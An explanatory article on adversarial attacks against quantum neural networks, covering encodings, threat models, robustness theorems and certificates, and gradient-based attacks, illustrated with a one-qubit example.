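# Adversarial attacks on quantum neural networks and their risks in networked systems

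## What is a quantum neural network, and what counts as an attack on one?

A quantum neural network (QNN) is a quantum circuit with adjustable gate angles, which an ordinary computer tunes until the circuit maps inputs to the right labels. Subhash Kak and Ron Chrisley independently published the first ideas on quantum neural computation in 1995. Later proposals varied widely, with some imitating single neurons and others building associative memories. Most researchers now train the circuit version, also called a "variational quantum circuit" or "parameterised quantum circuit". *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences by Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026), lists handwritten digits, medical images, radio signals and phases of matter among the data on which researchers have tested and fooled such models.

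Quantum neural networks (QNNs) share the well-known weaknesses of ordinary neural networks. A small, deliberate change to an input can make them give a wrong answer, bad training data can corrupt them, and a user can copy them by sending enough queries. QNNs also run on fragile hardware that usually belongs to someone else, which gives attackers options they would not have against a model on a private server.

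### Qubits, gates and measurement

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a vector

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle, \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1,$$

where the complex numbers α and β are its amplitudes. A measurement returns 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$, and it destroys the superposition in the process. A register of n qubits has $2^n$ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits.

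Gates change a state without measuring it. Each gate is a unitary matrix, so it keeps the total probability at 1 and another gate can undo it. For example, the rotation $R_Y(\theta)$ turns $|0\rangle$ into $\cos(\theta/2)|0\rangle + \sin(\theta/2)|1\rangle$. A two-qubit gate such as the controlled-NOT, which flips one qubit when the other is 1, can entangle the pair, leaving them in a joint state that can't be described by giving each qubit's state separately. Measuring both qubits of $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ always gives matching results, though each qubit is equally likely to give 0 or 1.

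Physicists describe that coin, or a qubit disturbed by noise, with a density matrix ρ. For a state known exactly, $\rho = |\psi\rangle\langle\psi|$. For a system that is in state $|\psi_k\rangle$ with probability $p_k$, $\rho = \sum_k p_k |\psi_k\rangle\langle\psi_k|$. The average result of measuring a quantity M is $\mathrm{Tr}(M\rho)$. The most important quantity here is Z, which has the value +1 for the outcome 0 and −1 for the outcome 1.

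Density matrices also give a way to say how different two states are. The trace distance is half the 1-norm of their difference,

$$T(\rho,\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\rho-\sigma\|_1,$$

where the 1-norm adds up the absolute eigenvalues. It is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that some measurement can always tell apart. Someone who receives one of two equally likely states, and who makes the best possible measurement, names the right one with probability $(1+T)/2$.

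A real device estimates the average of Z by running the circuit many times. Each run, called a shot, returns one result. The average over N shots has a statistical error of at most $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with 1,000 shots the error is at most about 0.03. A simulator on an ordinary computer can calculate the average directly, without sampling, at least for small circuits.

Noise also affects a QNN's answers. Razavi-Far and colleagues put typical qubit error rates between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, compared with about one in $10^{13}$ or better for classical hardware. The effect on a classifier depends on the kind of noise. Depolarising noise, in the form Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) use to test QNN security in *SoK*, applies one of three flips at random with total probability p. This multiplies the average of Z by $1 - 4p/3$, so for the small p of a working device it weakens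 an answer without changing its sign. Amplitude damping of strength $\gamma$, in which a qubit loses energy and falls towards 0, changes an average z into $\gamma + (1-\gamma)z$. This moves the average towards +1 and can turn a weakly negative answer positive without any attack.

### From an input to a label

A prediction takes three steps, which Benedetti, Lloyd and Sack (2019), in *Parameterized quantum circuits as machine learning models*, laid out in a form that the field still uses. An encoding circuit U(x) writes the input into the qubits, a trainable circuit V(θ) transforms the result, and a measurement turns it back into ordinary numbers. In one line, the output is

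$$f(x;\theta) = \langle 0|\,U^\dagger(x)\,V^\dagger(\theta)\,M\,V(\theta)\,U(x)\,|0\rangle,$$

with M the measured quantity and $|0\rangle$ short for all qubits starting at 0. Software before and after the circuit can rescale the data or combine several outputs.

The choice of encoding decides how a change in the data becomes a change in the state, so it comes up again and again in work on attacks. Angle encoding gives each feature its own qubit and uses the feature as a rotation angle:

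$$|x\rangle = \bigotimes_{i=1}^{N}\left(\cos\tfrac{x_i}{2}\,|0\rangle + \sin\tfrac{x_i}{2}\,|1\rangle\right).$$

The circuit is short, but an image of 16 by 16 pixels needs 256 qubits. Notation also varies between papers. *Robust data encodings for quantum classifiers* (LaRose and Coyle, 2020) writes the same encoding without the halves, so the same change in $x_i$ turns the qubit twice as far. A change of 0.1 may therefore have different effects in different papers.

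Amplitude encoding stores the features as the amplitudes themselves:

$$|x\rangle = \frac{1}{\|x\|_2}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} x_i\,|i\rangle.$$

The pair (3, 4) becomes $0.6|0\rangle + 0.8|1\rangle$. The same 256 pixels fit into 8 qubits, since $2^8 = 256$. However, LaRose and Coyle point out that preparing a general state of n qubits takes time that grows as $2^n$. Dividing by the norm also discards overall scale, so an image and a copy of it twice as bright produce the same state.

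Re-uploading inserts the features several times, with trainable gates in between. Pérez-Salinas, Cervera-Lierta and colleagues (2019), in *Data re-uploading for a universal quantum classifier*, motivated it by the no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state. A classical network feeds the same input to every neuron of its first layer. A quantum circuit cannot copy its encoded input that way, but the classical data are still at hand and can go in again:

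$$|\psi\rangle = U(\phi_N)\,U(x)\cdots U(\phi_2)\,U(x)\,U(\phi_1)\,U(x)\,|0\rangle.$$

With enough repetitions, a single qubit can in principle approximate any continuous function, so a designer can use fewer qubits and a longer circuit. *The effect of data encoding on the expressive power* (2020) shows that the output is a partial Fourier series in the data, and that repeating the encoding gates adds higher frequencies. For example, two rotations by x in a row produce cos(2x), which changes faster with x than the cos(x) from a single rotation. *Re-uploading quantum data* (Cha, Park and Lee, 2026) extends the method to inputs that are quantum states.

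The tutorial *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning* (Wendlinger and Tscharke, 2024) gives an example of a QNN that sorts 16-by-16 images of four symbols using 8 simulated qubits. It has 32 layers with three rotation angles per qubit, for a total of 768 angles, exactly enough to insert each of the 256 pixels three times. Each angle is a pixel value times a trainable weight, plus a trainable offset. Between the rotations, fixed gates entangle the qubits.

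For the last step, the simplest rule for two classes is a majority vote over the shots of one qubit, which is equivalent to taking the sign of the average of Z. For four classes, Wendlinger and Tscharke measure Z on four qubits and choose the label with the largest value.

### Training by measurement

Training means choosing θ so that the outputs match the labels of known examples. A loss function L measures the mismatch, and a classical optimiser lowers it by repeating $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L$, where η is a small step size. The optimiser runs in ordinary software and uses the quantum processor only for measurements.

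So the gradient has to come out of measurements as well. Classical networks get theirs by backpropagation, which stores and reuses intermediate values, but measuring the intermediate state of a quantum circuit disturbs the computation. Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware*, set out the usual way round this, the parameter-shift rule, which extends earlier work by Mitarai and others. For a gate that rotates one qubit by the angle $\theta_j$,

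$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f\!\left(\theta_j+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right) - f\!\left(\theta_j-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)\right].$$

The optimiser needs the circuit's output at two shifted angles and no new kind of circuit. The formula looks like the familiar approximation that compares two nearby points, except that it is exact and the points are far apart. The distance helps on real devices, where two readings a tiny step apart would differ by less than their own error. The rule holds for the average f, and the gradient of the loss then follows by the chain rule. (Razavi-Far and colleagues write it for the loss directly, which is right only if the loss is linear in f.)

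On a quantum device, training the tutorial's 768 angles would take 1,536 circuit evaluations per image per step. At 1,000 shots per evaluation, the tutorial's four passes over 200 training images would take about 1.2 billion shots. On a simulator, the entire tutorial, including the attack, runs in about five minutes. Larger models face another problem, called the barren plateau. In many circuits, the gradients shrink exponentially as qubits or layers are added, until they are too small to guide the optimiser.

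### One qubit, one flip

The smallest useful example has one qubit and one feature. Encode x as $R_Y(x)$, measure Z, and assign class A if the average is positive and class B if it is negative. The average is

$$\langle Z\rangle = \cos^2\tfrac{x}{2} - \sin^2\tfrac{x}{2} = \cos x,$$

so the boundary between the classes lies at π/2, or about 1.5708. A trainable gate $R_Y(\theta)$ after the encoding would change the output to cos(x + θ), and training would slide the boundary to wherever the examples put it. Leave θ at zero here.

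At x = 1.4 the average is 0.170 and the answer is A. The parameter-shift rule works on angles that carry data as well as on trainable ones, and here it gives a slope of −0.985. Because the slope is negative, an attacker can lower the average by increasing x. Adding 0.171 takes x to 1.571, where the average is just below zero and the answer becomes B.

An exact simulator would report that flip. On a device, the average at 1.571 is so close to zero (−0.0002) that a run of 1,000 shots gives B only about half the time. To get B in about 99.9% of such runs, the attacker has to add roughly 0.27. Using too few shots can also produce B without an attack. With only 100, the untouched input at 1.4 comes out as B three or four times in a hundred. "A successful attack" therefore means something different on a simulator than on hardware, even before accounting for device noise.

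An input changed slightly and on purpose, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, is an adversarial example. Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, who carried the idea over to quantum classifiers, describe the search for one as training turned around. Training keeps the data fixed and lowers the loss by changing the parameters. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and raises the loss by changing the input:

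$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(h(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big).$$

Here h is the trained model, y the correct label, δ the change, and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript p specifies how size is measured. With p = ∞, the budget limits the largest change to any single feature; with p = 2, it limits the ordinary length of δ. An input's certified radius is a size up to which provably no change can flip the model's answer. In Wendlinger and Tscharke's tutorial, a budget of 0.1 per pixel was enough to make the model mislabel all four displayed images, which a person could still read easily.

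An attacker may also leave $x$ alone and act on the encoded state. The budget then limits how far the state can move, for instance by capping the trace distance, $T(\rho,\rho') \le \epsilon$. This requires some control over the machine, whereas changing data requires only the ability to submit an input. The exception is a model whose inputs are already quantum states, as in the simulations where Lu and colleagues classified states of a simple model of a magnet. A direct attack can also aim for any state within the budget, while $R_Y$ produces only states with real amplitudes. For the single qubit at 1.4, this freedom barely helps, because changing $x$ already moves the state almost straight toward the boundary. Either attack must move the state a trace distance of about 0.085 to flip the classification.

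With more features, the same limit on the change to each feature allows a larger change in the quantum state. Changing one angle-encoded feature by 0.1 moves the state by a trace distance of 0.05. Changing 256 of them by 0.1 each moves it by 0.69, though the budget in the p = ∞ sense is still 0.1. Knowing only that ε = 0.1 is therefore not enough to work out how far an attack can move the state.

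### Where the models run

In late 2026, QNNs run mostly in simulators and on small, noisy processors that users rent over the cloud. Nowmi and colleagues name the cloud services IBM Quantum, Amazon Braket and Microsoft Azure Quantum. *Entangled Threats* (Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2025), a study by German and Austrian research groups, companies and Germany's federal security office, describes the usual routine. A user submits a job through an online interface, and the provider's software translates the circuit into the gates of a particular device (transpilation). The job then waits in a queue for a processor that other customers also use.

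Many experiments use quantum hardware either to train a model or to run it, but not both. Lakhdar-Hamina, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware*, trained a digit classifier on a classical computer and then ran it on a trapped-ion machine and on IBM processors. By contrast, the company Kipu Quantum has a framework that uses a quantum processor during training and deploys the finished model on classical hardware, according to a press release in The Quantum Insider's *Kipu Quantum Makes Quantum-Enhanced AI Deployable in Production* (2026). The split matters for security because someone who tampers with a quantum processor can reach only the stage that runs on it.

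Commercial use of QNNs remains limited. *AI workloads won't run at scale on quantum hardware soon* (Davison, 2026) reports the research firm Gartner's view that hybrid methods, which combine small quantum circuits with classical AI, serve research and vendor-assisted pilots but not production. Gartner expects no large company to run AI at scale on quantum hardware by 2028. A search for QNNs in security-critical use found none, though an undisclosed one could exist.

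Hardware limits explain much of this. NAND Research's *Quantum Cloud* gives IBM's target for 2026 as running circuits of 7,500 gates on its Nighthawk processors. If each gate had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a circuit of that length would run without an error about once in 1,800 attempts. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, nearly half the runs would be error-free.

### Describing an attacker

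A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can access, and when. Without one, it is hard to judge a claim that a QNN is "vulnerable". Debus and colleagues complain that much of the literature either omits the threat model or assumes attackers with unrealistic powers.

Researchers classify the goals of these attacks using the standard categories of computer security. An attack on confidentiality steals something, such as the trained parameters or the training data. An attack on integrity makes the model give wrong outputs, and an attack on availability makes it unusable, for example by flooding a shared processor with jobs that raise the noise for everyone. An untargeted integrity attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted one aims for a particular label, such as making the model read every altered 7 as a 9.

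Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the whole model, including its parameters and gradients, to black-box, where they see only the model's outputs in response to queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Razavi-Far and colleagues give the example of an insider at a cloud provider who knows a customer's encoding circuit but not the trainable part. These terms are used loosely. Nowmi and colleagues, for instance, classify attacks by "access" and count flipping training labels as a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about the model but can write to its training set. It is clearer to treat what the attacker knows and where the attack enters as separate questions.

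Most attacks happen either during training or during use. A backdoor attack spans both, because the attacker plants the backdoor before the model is deployed and triggers it afterwards. Razavi-Far and colleagues distinguish four points of entry for attacks.

| Point of entry | What the attacker does there | Who could be in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Alters data sent for classification, training data, or the encoded state | A user, a data supplier, an insider |
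| Circuit | Adds or changes gates, often while software translates the circuit | An insider at the provider, whoever controls the compiler |
| Measurement | Exploits readout errors to learn results or distort them | Another customer, an insider |
| Hardware | Disturbs the qubits, or reads side channels such as timing and power use | Another customer, an insider, someone beside the machine |

In these terms, the flip at x = 1.4 is a white-box, untargeted attack on integrity, made through the input while the network is in use. Most published work studies attacks of this kind and assumes the attacker has only ordinary computers. Attackers who own a quantum computer, or who can heat or irradiate the processor, have been studied much less.

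This definition of an attack excludes accidental errors caused by device noise, although an attacker may disguise an attack as noise or make the noise worse. It also excludes using a quantum computer to attack a classical neural network.

A real attacker can fit more than one row of the table. Debus and colleagues model attacks as chains in which one step supplies what the next one needs. For example, someone who shares a processor with a victim might use a side channel to work out the structure of the victim's circuit, moving from black-box to grey-box access, and then use that knowledge to plant altered gates during transpilation.

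## Why can a small change to the input flip the answer?

The attack at x = 1.4 needed only a small change to x because the output there was 0.170 on a scale from −1 to +1, close to the decision boundary. At x = 0.2 the output is 0.98, and an attacker would have to change x eight times as much. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) therefore identifies points close to a decision boundary as the ones an attacker can exploit. A model's fragility depends on how many of its inputs lie that close. Theorists have reached very different conclusions about how fragile these models are, mostly because they considered different inputs.

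### Why random states crowd the boundary

On a globe, the band within a tenth of a radius of the equatorial plane covers a tenth of the surface, but on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions it covers 99.8%. A random point on such a sphere almost never lies far along any given axis, because so many other directions are at right angles to that axis. Nearly all the points on a high-dimensional sphere also lie close to any other surface that cuts it into two equal parts, an effect called concentration of measure.

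The possible states of n qubits, each described by $d = 2^n$ amplitudes, form a sphere whose dimension roughly doubles with every added qubit. If the inputs are spread uniformly over this sphere and the model measures Z on one qubit, the outputs average zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which is 0.58 for one qubit, 0.031 for 10 and 0.001 for 20. Training doesn't change this spread, because the circuit only rotates the sphere, and uniformly distributed points stay uniformly distributed after any rotation.

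At 20 qubits, reading the sign of a typical output would take about a million shots, so a model that had to classify such states would hardly work even without an attacker.

### How small a change is enough

Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, drew the consequence for security. Their theorem covers any quantum classifier. It describes each input by the unitary matrix that prepares it from a fixed starting state, and it assumes that these unitaries are uniformly random. Let μ be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The adversarial risk is the share that have a misclassified input within distance ε. To keep that risk below R, the attacker's budget must satisfy

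$$\epsilon^2 < \frac{4}{d}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\mu(1-R)}\right).$$

With an error rate of 1% and an accepted risk of one half, the logarithm is ln 400, or about 6.0. The attacker's budget ε must then stay below about 0.15 for 10 qubits (d = 1,024) and about 0.005 for 20 qubits (d = 1,048,576). An attacker with a larger budget can put more than half of the inputs at risk, even though the classifier gets only 1% wrong without an attack.

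The distance here is the Hilbert–Schmidt distance between unitaries. To compute it, you subtract one matrix from the other, add up the squared magnitudes of the entries, and take the square root. Two unrelated unitaries on 10 qubits are typically about 45 apart, so 0.15 is tiny. The trace distance between two states is never larger than the distance between the unitaries that prepare them, so the states also have to move by at most 0.15 and 0.005.

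The proof starts with the 1% of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and adds everything within a distance $\epsilon_1$. Because of concentration, this set grows very fast, and it exceeds half of all inputs by the time $\epsilon_1^2 = (4/d)\ln(\sqrt{2}/\mu)$. A second step $\epsilon_2$, with 1 − R in place of μ, then takes it past R. The total distance is $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, but Liu and Wittek's formula adds the squares, which gives a somewhat smaller number. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2021) restates the result by adding the distances themselves, which gives 0.20 for 10 qubits and 0.006 for 20. Both versions depend on d in the same way, and the distance halves with every two extra qubits.

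The theorem applies only if the model already makes some errors, as almost any model that learns from examples does. It proves that a misclassified state is nearby but doesn't give a way to find it. Liu and Wittek add that the nearest errors may be so sparse that a random disturbance would never hit one, and only someone deliberately aiming for them would reach them. They also use the theorem to estimate how much work it takes to check states that someone else has prepared.

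### One input against several classifiers

An attacker may not know which model will receive the altered input. Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, asked how much further the input has to move to endanger k classifiers at once. They use the same random inputs and the same distance between unitaries. A share $R_0$ of inputs is at risk from all k as soon as

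$$\epsilon^2 \ge \frac{4}{d}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2k}{\mu_{\min}(1-R_0)}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the lowest error rate among the classifiers. Since k appears only inside the logarithm, extra classifiers cost the attacker very little. Going from one to eight at 10 qubits, with the same error rate and risk as before, raises ε from 0.15 to 0.18.

The theorem is weaker than the term "universal adversarial example" suggests. An attacker needs a single state that every classifier misclassifies, but the theorem proves only that each classifier misclassifies some state within ε of the input. With eight classifiers, these could be eight different states.

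Gong and Deng found such states in simulation. They trained eight models (two quantum convolutional networks and six layered circuits of different depths) on 16-by-16 images of handwritten digits, and produced single altered images that fooled all eight. The overlap (fidelity) between the altered and original states was about 96%, which corresponds to a trace distance of about 0.28. For eight qubits, the theorem's threshold is about 0.36 at a 1% error rate and a risk of one half, so the attack did not need concentration of measure to succeed. A likelier explanation is that models trained on the same data make similar mistakes. In a second task, sorting 100 states of a simple magnet, all eight models misclassified the same five states before any had been altered.

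### Real data are not random states

Liao and colleagues' main objection is that nobody wants to classify uniformly random states. Their example is a model that tells images of 0 from images of 1, with one qubit per pixel. The states that encode images this way have no entanglement, and such states make up exactly zero of the whole sphere, in the sense that a line takes up none of the area of a page. A theorem about the average state therefore doesn't establish how close an image of a 0 lies to the boundary.

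It isn't clear what the theorem would mean for such a model. Liu and Wittek's μ is defined only if every state has a correct label, including the overwhelming majority that encode no image. Liao and colleagues avoid this requirement by counting any change of answer as a success for the attacker, even if the new answer isn't wrong. But the states that encode no image are still a problem if the model has a third label for "not a digit". That label then covers practically the whole sphere, so no boundary divides the sphere into sizeable parts, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a small change can flip the answer.

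Liao and colleagues describe realistic data using an idea from image generators, which turn a list of random numbers with a bell-curve distribution, called the latent vector, into an image. If the generator is smooth, nearby latent vectors produce similar images. Because of concentration of measure, if no class holds more than half of the data, at least half of all latent vectors lie close to one that gets a different answer. The distance is at most about 1.36 times the standard deviation of each number, however long the list is. It remains to determine how far apart the two encoded states can be.

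Suppose a step in the latent space changes the image by a total of c, summed over all n pixels, and c stays the same as n grows. If the change is spread evenly, each pixel changes by c/n. In angle encoding, the effects of n small rotations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the state moves by about $\sqrt{n}\cdot c/n = c/\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant. Liao and colleagues obtain this $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling for the 1-norm distance between density matrices, which is twice the trace distance. Going from 10 to 20 qubits divides this distance by 1.4. Under Liu and Wittek's theorem, the same increase in qubits divides the distance by 32.

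The $1/\sqrt{n}$ decline depends on c staying fixed, though. If a designer quadruples the number of pixels by scanning the same pictures more finely, the total difference between two pictures also roughly quadruples, and the decline disappears. Liao and colleagues note that for generators without a fixed limit on how fast images can change, the scaling has to be estimated numerically.

The result is also an upper limit on how robust any classifier could be on such data, and a trained one may be far less robust. For ordinary neural networks, similar limits have turned out to be ten to a hundred times higher than the robustness of actual models. So the argument removes the reason to expect exponential fragility on realistic data, but it doesn't show that any particular input is safe.

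### A guarantee from the output itself

Dowling, West and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, prove a floor. Take a QNN that answers by the sign of its output y, where y lies between −1 and +1. Their Theorem 1 fixes the answer for every state σ close enough to the original state ρ:

$$\|\rho-\sigma\|_1 < |y| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{same answer.}$$

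The output changes by $\mathrm{Tr}(M(\rho-\sigma))$, which can't exceed $\|\rho-\sigma\|_1$ because every outcome of M has absolute value at most 1. To change sign, the output has to move by at least |y|.

In the one-qubit example, y = cos 1.4 = 0.170. Changing x by δ moves the state by 2 sin(δ/2) in the 1-norm, so the theorem certifies every δ up to 0.170. The answer changes at 0.171. The two limits are this close because a change in x at x = 1.4 moves the state almost straight towards the boundary. At x = 0.2 the gap is larger, with changes certified up to 1.02 and the answer changing at 1.37. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) gives other certificates, but this one needs only the output that the model already produces.

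On a device, statistical error from the shots reduces the certificate. If 1,000 shots average 0.170, a user who wants 99.9% confidence must subtract about 0.1 and can certify only about 0.07. Certifying 0.16 would take more than 90,000 shots. Noise that weakens the output also reduces the certificate. For a model with several classes, like the four-symbol classifier in Wendlinger and Tscharke's tutorial, the same reasoning gives a 1-norm radius of half the gap between the two largest Z averages.

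Theorem 1 also shows that the earlier papers made a mistake. Liu and Wittek, like Liao and colleagues, convert distances between unitaries into distances between states and conclude that the tolerable change falls as 1/d. Under Liao and colleagues' version, half of all random 20-qubit states would lie within a 1-norm distance of 0.00001 of a state with a different answer. But the typical output for random states of this size is 0.001, so if the model answers by sign, Theorem 1 guarantees that about 99% of them keep their answer under a change that small.

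Liu and Wittek's conversion is wrong because their inequality assumes that changing one state requires the unitary to change by a similar amount on all $d$ basis states. A unitary can turn one state into another and leave nearly everything else unchanged. For random states, the change needed to flip the answer shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, in both the trace distance and the distance between unitaries. This is still exponential in the number of qubits, but at 20 qubits it is about a thousand times larger than $1/d$.

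### From states back to features

Most attackers can change pixels or other input features but not quantum states, so a useful guarantee has to be stated in terms of those features. Such a guarantee depends on the encoding, which maps the features to a quantum state.

With angle encoding, changing each of N features by δ moves the state by about $\sqrt{N}\,\delta$ in the 1-norm, as long as the total is small. Theorem 1 then allows a change of about

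$$\delta < \frac{|y|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

per feature. For 256 pixels and a fairly confident output of 0.5, that is about 0.03. The budget of 0.1 per feature that turned up earlier moves the state by 1.38 in the 1-norm. No output can be larger than 1, so the theorem can't certify any 256-feature input against that budget, however sure the model is. An attack of that size might still fail, but it would take some other argument to prove it.

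With amplitude encoding, changing the data vector by a fraction r of its length moves the state by at most 2r in the 1-norm. With an output of 0.5, the user can certify any change up to a quarter of the image vector's length. If every pixel changes by the same amount, each can change by up to a quarter of the image's typical brightness, whatever the number of pixels, so the $\sqrt{N}$ factor disappears. The limit is lower for dark images than for bright ones.

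Re-uploading is the hardest case, because the attacker's change enters the circuit several times and there is no single encoded state to compare. A crude bound is still possible, because changing one rotation angle by δ moves any state by at most δ in the 1-norm. Suppose a two-class model has as many angles as the tutorial's classifier, where 256 pixels enter three times each, and every pixel has a weight of 1. If each pixel changes by δ, the final state moves by at most 768δ. For an output of 0.5, the bound then guarantees the same answer only if δ < 0.00065. The true tolerance is probably much larger, since 768 small rotations seldom all move the state in the same direction, but the general argument can't rule out that they do. The circuit can entangle qubits before later features enter, and entangled qubits can respond to a common rotation far more strongly than separate ones.

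Dowling and colleagues assume an attacker who alters only the classical data, before it is encoded. The inequality behind Theorem 1 holds whatever moves the encoded state, so it would also cover an attacker who tampers with that state directly, provided the user knows how far the attacker can move it. It doesn't cover an attacker who changes the trainable gates or the measurement, because that changes the rule that produces the answer and makes the original output meaningless.

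### Scrambling, chaos and universal attacks

Theorem 1 treats the circuit as a black box, but examining how the circuit transforms the measurement can reveal more. Tracing the measured quantity $M$ backwards through the trainable circuit $V$ gives $O = V^\dagger M V$, and the output is $\mathrm{Tr}(O\rho)$. Changing an angle-encoded feature rotates only its own qubit, so if $O$ doesn't involve that qubit, the change has no effect.

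In a circuit with few layers, O involves few qubits. Suppose the qubits stand in a line and each layer of gates pairs a qubit with at most one neighbour. After L layers, the measurement of one qubit can depend on at most 2L of the inputs, so an attacker who controls only features outside that range cannot affect it. In a longer circuit, O spreads over the whole register, which physicists call scrambling. They measure it with the out-of-time-order correlator, which tracks how strongly a rotation of one qubit interferes with a measurement of another. Dowling and colleagues prove that a classifier with too little scrambling is safe from local attacks, which touch only a few qubits.

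If a model ignores a feature, attackers can't use that feature to fool it, but the model also loses any useful information the feature contains. An attacker who can choose which features to alter will choose the ones that affect the model's answer.

A universal attack makes the same change to every input. For angle encoding, this change is a fixed set of rotations W, and to reverse every answer it has to turn O into its negative, $W^\dagger O W = -O$. This is easy in a simple circuit such as the one-qubit model, where adding π to x turns cos x into −cos x for every x. Scrambling alone doesn't prevent this. Clifford circuits, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, can spread a Z measurement on one qubit over all the qubits, but the result is still a product of single-qubit measurements. Rotating just one of those qubits by π can flip the sign of the product and so reverse every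 answer.

Chaotic circuits go further and turn O into a quantity so entangled that no set of separate single-qubit rotations comes close to reversing it. In the extreme case of a completely random circuit, one can calculate what a fixed change does. Over uniformly random states, the correlation between the outputs before and after is very nearly

$$\prod_i \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\delta_i}{2}\right),$$

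where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature i. For 256 features and changes of 0.1 each, this comes to 0.53, whichever features the attacker raises and whichever they lower. Careful design gains nothing over random changes of the same size. Dowling and colleagues' third result extends protection from universal attacks to classifiers that are sufficiently chaotic. This part rests on a conjecture from many-body physics about how complex a measurement becomes in a chaotic system. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on it.

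Gong and Deng prove a related result for uniformly random inputs. Applying the same unitary to every input leaves their distribution unchanged, so the average error rate μ stays the same, provided each altered state is judged by its own true label. For 1,000 random inputs, the measured error rate would differ from μ by more than 0.043 less than 5% of the time. Real data give the attacker a better chance because they occupy a small region of the sphere, and one rotation can move all of them out of it. In simulation, a single perturbation made one of the convolutional networks misclassify images of both a 1 and a 9, but the perturbation was large, leaving a fidelity of only about 78%.

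None of this applies to amplitude encoding, for which Dowling and colleagues offer no guarantee against universal attacks. Adding the same pattern to every image and then rescaling isn't a rotation, and it can push different images towards the same state. *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2024) proves that a strong enough pattern sends every input to one class. But for d = 256, the condition in the proof requires a pattern about 1,000 times as long as the image vector, which leaves hardly any of the image. Whether a faint pattern works has to be tested on the trained model.

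### What limits a trained model

The number of qubits alone doesn't determine how easy a QNN is to fool. A QNN becomes exponentially fragile when its inputs resemble uniformly random states or its circuit behaves like a random one, because in both cases the outputs shrink towards zero. A trained model that gives clear answers on its real data is in neither situation, and its certificate at each input is as large as its output there. *Q-MALDetect* (2026), a study of malware detection from images, gives some practical support for this, reporting that robustness neither rose nor fell steadily with the number of qubits. Its models were small, so the result can't rule out fragility at larger sizes, where the theorems would matter more.

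However, the encoding limits how clear the answers can be. Suppose two inputs from opposite classes are a trace distance T apart after encoding. Their outputs can differ by at most 2T, so if both are classified correctly, at least one output must be no larger than T in size. This limit matters for amplitude-encoded pictures because brightness values are never negative, and the vectors of two different pictures often point in similar directions. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95, T is 0.31, and no amount of training can give both images correct outputs larger than that. The large per-pixel budget that amplitude encoding seemed to offer for an output of 0.5 therefore isn't available for such a pair.

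Angle encoding can place different images almost as far apart as states can be. This allows confident outputs, but the same sensitivity to the input lets many small changes add up. At four qubits, *Q-MALDetect* found the angle-encoded model less vulnerable than the amplitude-encoded one to four of five attacks, with both at 99.0% training accuracy. But the amplitude-encoded model received 16 features and the angle-encoded model only four, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

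A designer also can't have all of Dowling and colleagues' protections at once. A local measurement protects against changes to distant features, but resisting universal attacks requires a circuit that spreads the measurement everywhere. As that circuit approaches full randomness, its outputs shrink to about $1/\sqrt{d}$ on every ordinary input, and the radius from Theorem 1 shrinks with them. Such circuits are also the most prone to barren plateaus, so they would be hard to train.

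A model can have high confidence on average, and even on every training example, but low confidence on some new inputs. Liao and colleagues point out that training pushes the boundary away from the training examples, and it can end up in a region where plenty of new data will fall. The certificate therefore has to be based on the output for each new input, not on the training results.

Many image classifiers called "quantum" put an ordinary neural network in front of the circuit. *QShield* (2026) notes that these hybrids differ from the setting the theorems assume, since the attacker changes the picture, the circuit receives only a processed version of it, and a classical prediction may then be combined with the circuit's output. If the ordinary network magnifies a small change tenfold, a certificate that covers changes of up to 0.03 in each circuit input covers changes of only up to 0.003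 per pixel. If the classical prediction can override the circuit's output, a certificate for the circuit doesn't guarantee the final answer.

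## How are trained models fooled, and what have experiments found?

Outside the region that a certificate covers, an attacker still has to find a change that fools the model. If each of 256 pixels can go up or down by a fixed amount, there are $2^{256}$ possible changes. An attacker who knows the model uses its gradient to choose one.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

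$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x;\theta),y)\big).$$

The attacker calculates how the loss changes with each feature, then moves every feature by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within the p = ∞ budget would raise it more.

In the one-qubit model at x = 1.4, the loss rises with x, so the sign of its gradient is +1. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the input to 1.5, where the output is 0.071 and the answer is still A. With ε = 0.2, it changes the input to 1.6, where the output is −0.029 and the answer is B.

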